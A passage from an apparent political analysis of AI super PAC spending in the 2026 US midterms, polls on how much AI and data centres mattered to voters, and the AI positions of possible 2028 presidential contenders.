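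Observers told Sledge that the industry had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. Neither network has confirmed that this was why it retreated from competitive seats. Money also has less effect in a general election, where party labels guide most voters and many other groups are spending, so the retreat might have made sense even for a popular industry. Fear of public opinion would better explain why Leading the Future continued to support candidates but chose places where opponents could hardly use its help to defeat them.

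The main exception was South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, was in a close race. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million to help her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

| Race | AI super PAC support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R), from American Mission and Building the Future | Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
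| Montana, 1st House district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from American Mission | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D) |
| Florida, 25th House district | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First's network; $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future's | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First's network | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

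According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which network backed them. In Florida, the network that wants more regulation backed the losing Republican. A national swing to the Democrats explains these results more simply than AI does. The nickname may still have hurt Graham, since it tied the industry's money to something voters already disliked, but she lost by more than four points in a year when many Republicans without such a nickname also lost.

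The AI industry had hoped for support from both parties but was becoming more dependent on Republicans. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that by late October, groups favourable to the industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats.

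AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. Stan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, enough to threaten other candidates in the next campaign.

### Whether legislators became bolder

Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other politicians. If legislators concluded that writing a strict AI law brings millions of dollars in attacks, some would decide not to write one. This effect is difficult to measure because there is no record of the bills that nobody introduces.

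An ambitious legislator could have learned from the Manhattan race that sponsoring a strict bill would attract $8 million in attacks, but also twice as much support and national fame. Kovacevich similarly said that Leading the Future promises to target legislators who regulate without the industry's agreement, while Public First promises to protect them. A legislator who believes both promises has less to fear than one who faced Fairshake in 2024, when no comparable network was spending on the other side.

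Lasher kept his position on AI after winning, and Fiefia said that his focus would not change in the Senate. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic". Carson told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills in Congress and more discussion of them. He has an interest in saying so, and he attributed the change both to politics and to worries about powerful new models.

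Signs of caution either predate the primaries or have other explanations. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act months before any primary, and she seems to have been influenced more by negotiation with the industry and California's example than by fear of voters. Congress passed no general AI law before the midterms. Kovacevich told WYSU that members were putting little energy into writing federal standards, but a divided Congress often avoids hard subjects in an election year. Republican leaders failed several times to override state AI laws, which suggests many members were unwilling to side openly with the industry on that point.

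State legislators may be under more pressure than members of Congress. States have written most of the AI rules so far, a state race costs far less to influence, and a legislator in Utah or Texas cannot count on $13 million from Public First. According to WYSU, Meta and Google's parent company are both funding a super PAC for California's legislative races, and Meta is also funding others in Texas and California. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes groups on both sides of the regulation debate entering state contests.

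Researchers could test whether the spending deterred state legislators by listing those who sponsored strict AI bills before Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and checking how many sponsored another in 2027. They would need to compare this group with sponsors of bills on other technology subjects, since legislators drop bills for many reasons, and to look separately at states where the super PACs spent money. If sponsors of AI bills in those states stopped more often than those elsewhere, the spending probably deterred them, even though it elected few candidates.

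## Who votes on AI, and what the 2028 presidential contenders are doing about it

Most Americans worry about AI, roughly a third say it matters to their vote, and between 1% and 3% call AI or data centres their top issue. Only people who choose candidates by their positions on AI satisfy the fourth premise of the primary argument, and polls provide the least information about them.

### Who worries

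The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among those surveyed, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

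The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and Democrats drove much of the increase, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

More voters oppose data centres when they are closer to home. In a Stockton University poll cited in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026), New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. In the CBS exit poll in November, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

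Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterms. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In an earlier NBC News poll, in March, 20% preferred the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2026).

By November, Democrats had a 21-point lead on data centres among voters in battleground districts, according to a Hart Research poll for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy. Neither party had led in August, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported. Democrats had paid for $234 million of the $311 million in advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, which may have helped. But people who have just voted for a party tend to prefer it on most subjects, and Climate Power wanted this result.

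### How much it counts in a vote

Polls on how much AI or data centres count in voting decisions give figures from 1% to 57%. Lundry compares the exit polls with a survey by TrueDot. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from Election Day, and *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures from AP-NORC and Gallup. The lowest figure comes from the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, presented it at a Newsweek event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

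| What people said | Poll, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | NBC exit poll | 56% |
| Limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | 42% |
| AI was among the most important issues in their vote | AP-NORC, October, adults | 35% |
| Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | TrueDot, registered voters | 33% |
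| Data centre construction was extremely important to their vote | Gallup, October, registered voters | 30% |
| AI and data centres were a crucial factor | NBC exit poll | 23% |
| Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | TrueDot, registered voters | 3% |
| AI was what drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |

The higher figures come from questions that let people call any number of issues important. In the AP-NORC poll that put AI at 35%, the economy was at 85%, the cost of living at 84% and health care at 69%. In NBC's exit poll, AI and data centres trailed government corruption, which 90% called a crucial or major factor, as well as the cost of living, the war in Iran and immigration enforcement.

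A TrueDot experiment shows how much question wording matters. TrueDot randomly split its 1,952 respondents in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote unless the question gives them an easy way to say it didn't.

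OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would benefit if politicians believed that few people vote on data centres, but its interest cannot explain the 24-point gap between the two random halves. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that NBC's October poll also found that 3% of voters named data centres as the country's most important issue. Alex Bores had the opposite interest. After losing in Manhattan, he launched an organisation whose poll of 1,502 registered voters also ranked AI last of 13 issues, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026).

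The figures of 1% and 3% may still be too low. Reason argues that voters' anger about data centres adds to their anger about prices. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres (23%), ahead of harm from AI itself (15%). A voter who blames a data centre for a high bill might tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote.

Asking voters for their single top issue is also too strict a test of what matters in a primary. A Democrat who cares most about the cost of living and second most about data centres may vote on the cost of living in November. But if the primary candidates all promise much the same on prices, that voter can choose between them on data centres.

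The opposite error is also possible, because someone who names data centres as their top issue may already prefer the candidate who opposes them, in which case the issue does not change their vote.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that people's worries don't always decide their votes. Most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In a Republican primary, those voters could act on the same opinion without leaving their party.

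### The size of an AI issue public

An issue public of 3% would help a candidate but would rarely decide a House primary alone. In a primary with 60,000 votes, it would be 1,800 people. If they all backed one candidate instead of splitting evenly, the margin would change by 3 points. With Cygnal's figure of 1%, it would change by 1 point. Bores lost by about four points, and Myrna Muñoz won her Oregon primary by nearly six. If these voters turned out for primaries at twice the rate of everyone else, a national 3% would become nearly 6% of the primary electorate.

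The share of voters who care most about an issue can be much higher in some places than it is nationally. Few Americans called immigration the country's most important problem in 2014, yet about a fifth of Dave Brat's voters in Virginia gave it as their main reason for choosing him. The share who choose a candidate based on data centres is probably also far higher where a developer has proposed one and a candidate is campaigning against it.

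National polls cannot show how many of these people vote in primaries. TrueDot's 3% is about 59 respondents, too few to break down reliably by party, let alone by turnout.

Age differences in views of AI give some reason to doubt that the issue will matter much in primaries. In NBC's March poll, AI's net rating was −44 among men under 35 and −41 among women under 35, but +2 among men over 50. Primary voters are older than the general electorate, although a presidential race brings in more young people. People who care strongly about AI should therefore have more influence in 2028 than in a midterm, but young people will still be a small part of the vote.

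People who care about AI also want different things. A voter worried about electricity bills may be content if technology companies pay for their own power. Climate Power counts at least 14 Democratic governors who have acted on data centres' energy use and costs or proposed rules for them. Those rules would not help someone worried about losing a job. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said at the Newsweek event that young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just beginning, and that he did not think the party had a robust answer yet.

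### Trump's supporters

Far fewer Republicans approve of Trump's AI policy than of his presidency as a whole. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 77% of Republicans approved of the way he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 18% disapproved of the policy and 42% were unsure.

When asked to choose, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, and 18% put innovation first. Only 28% thought Trump prioritized safety, so at least 45% put safety first without believing he does. Most of them evidently do not hold this against him, since 77% of Republicans approve of his presidency.

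Trump's most committed supporters are less opposed to local data centres than other Republicans, but more of them still oppose one than support one. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that Republicans opposed a local data centre by 52% to 18%. Among the strongest supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, the margin was 42% to 25%.

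In a CNBC poll, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). But 40% opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 29% supported one.

The split therefore depends partly on the issue. Most Republicans would agree with a candidate who opposed a local data centre, but a promise to pause AI development would offend a majority of the party's most loyal faction. If that faction votes in primaries more reliably than other Republicans, the party's primary electorate may be less hostile to the AI industry than Republicans as a whole.

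### Whether the general electorate cares less

The argument about motivated minorities usually assumes that people who vote on an issue in primaries are more concerned about it than the general electorate. Opinions on AI fit this assumption only in the Democratic Party, and the gap there is modest.

| Opinion | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
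| Opposes a data centre in own community (CBS exit poll) | 76% | 87% | 62% |
| Puts safety ahead of innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 76% | 80% | 73% |

Democrats are 4 to 12 points more concerned about AI than the public, and Republicans are 3 to 14 points less concerned. These figures cover each party's supporters or voters, who may differ from the people who vote in its primaries.

The assumption still holds for how much AI matters to voters. In a general election, at least, most people who worry about AI vote on other issues. A candidate who takes a strict position on AI to please a few committed primary voters would therefore face a November electorate that mostly agrees but doesn't feel strongly about it.

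Kamala Harris's fracking pledge became a liability in 2024 partly because Pennsylvania was divided over it. Support for AI safeguards is much broader. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of adults favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development, EconoTimes reports. Transformer, the site that published Stokel-Walker's article, ran a poll with PF Global under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown".

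A ban on new data centres would be riskier, because New Jersey voters were evenly split on data centres nationally. Mamo had heard plenty of anger about AI while campaigning, but did not think "banning America from building these things is a good idea".

The midterms left it unclear how much a hard line on data centres helps candidates in a general election. Democrats who took one won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Yet Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to emphasise it.

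### What the contenders have said

Possible Democratic candidates for 2028 talked much more about technology as 2026 went on. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes a count commissioned by Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation. The count covered nearly 30,000 posts on X from accounts linked to 21 of the possible candidates and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who held office. Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. By then only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases. The mentions were concentrated on data centres and phone bans in schools, which are closer to most voters' lives than the risks of advanced models.

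On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within a day, at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, had replied by calling for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026).

| Contender | Position | When |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (R), vice president | Opposes heavy regulation, which he thinks would help China and the biggest companies | February 2025, and again in September 2026 |
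| Ron DeSantis (R), governor of Florida | Among the loudest Republicans on regulating AI at state level | By October 2026 |
| Gavin Newsom (D), governor of California | Signed two bills on AI safety and called on Washington to regulate | The day after Coxon's resignation |
| Ro Khanna (D), House member for Silicon Valley | Wants a federal agency, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | Within days of the resignation |
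| JB Pritzker (D), governor of Illinois | Called for immediate action by the industry and Washington | Within a day of the resignation |
| Pete Buttigieg (D), former transportation secretary | Said AI "poses a threat to humanity" and wants oversight like that of nuclear energy or aviation | The Sunday after the resignation |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Kamala Harris and Jon Ossoff (D) | Commented on AI more often | During 2026 |

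Stokel-Walker also counts Marco Rubio, who became Trump's secretary of state in 2025, among the leading possible candidates. Rubio and Vance have both served in Trump's administration, so either would break with his own record by rejecting its AI policy.

### What is moving them

Of the contenders' positions, Vance's looks most like conviction, because he kept it while public disapproval of Trump's handling of AI grew. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned European leaders against burdensome regulation. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said their request felt like a "Trojan horse". UMass Poll recorded a 7-point rise in disapproval between March and September 2026 alone.

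Vance's Paris speech came six months before Leading the Future launched, so he was not responding to that network's money, although the AI industry's donors also want light regulation. Loyalty to Trump is harder to rule out as a motive, because a vice president can seldom contradict the president in public. Vance's suspicion of large technology companies lets him oppose regulation without seeming to side with them, which may help with Republican voters who distrust the industry.

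DeSantis is probably not courting donors to the industry's largest super PAC network, because the network dislikes his position. He could plausibly be appealing to primary voters. Because 42% of Republicans are unsure about Trump's AI policy, AI is one of the few subjects on which a Republican can differ from the president without offending most of the party. But he is also a governor, and governors of both parties have reasons to defend their states' power to make laws.

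Newsom timed his response to the news, but the two bills he signed were already in progress, since California's legislature had to pass them first and he could not have arranged that in a day. He chose to present them as national leadership while Coxon's warning was spreading. He had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so his record does not suggest a long-held conviction in favour of strict rules. Many of the companies affected are based in his state, and their money would normally discourage him from regulating them.

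Buttigieg and Harris hold no office, so they can make statements but cannot introduce or sign bills. Buttigieg made his statement on a national television programme five days after the resignation. By then Khanna had already proposed an agency modelled on those for nuclear power and aircraft, and Buttigieg made the same comparison. Khanna's proposal is strong evidence against pressure from industry donors, since many of them live in or near his district. But some people in the industry want more regulation, as Coxon did, and Public First's co-founder has said that employees of OpenAI and Google give to his side.

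Ossoff had a more immediate reason to talk about AI, because he was running for re-election to the Senate in November in Georgia, where data centres are spreading fast. His comments may have been meant for that state's general electorate. The greater number of comments from Ocasio-Cortez and Harris is weak evidence of motive. The rise among all 21 contenders is also weak evidence, because the count runs from January to mid-October and combines the weeks before Coxon's resignation with the surge after it.

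It is hard to tell whether the Democrats were responding to primary voters or to the public as a whole, because both want stricter rules. Most Americans support federal safety standards, for example, so proposing them pleases both groups. A pledge that most Democratic primary voters liked but the wider electorate did not, such as a permanent national ban on new data centres, would be better evidence of pressure from the primary. The speed of the reactions in September suggests that many politicians were following the news rather than polling or donors.

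If the Democratic contenders keep agreeing on AI, voters who care about it will have no reason to choose one over another on that issue. Those voters will have won the change in position they wanted before anyone votes, and the 2028 results will not show it. But with as many as 21 possible candidates, some may take a stricter position to stand out. In a crowded field where 25% of the vote is enough to lead, 3% of voters united behind the leader would supply about an eighth of the leader's votes.

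Vance and DeSantis already disagree about AI. If both run, Republican primary voters will have a clearer choice on the issue than Democratic primary voters will, even though fewer Republicans are worried about it.
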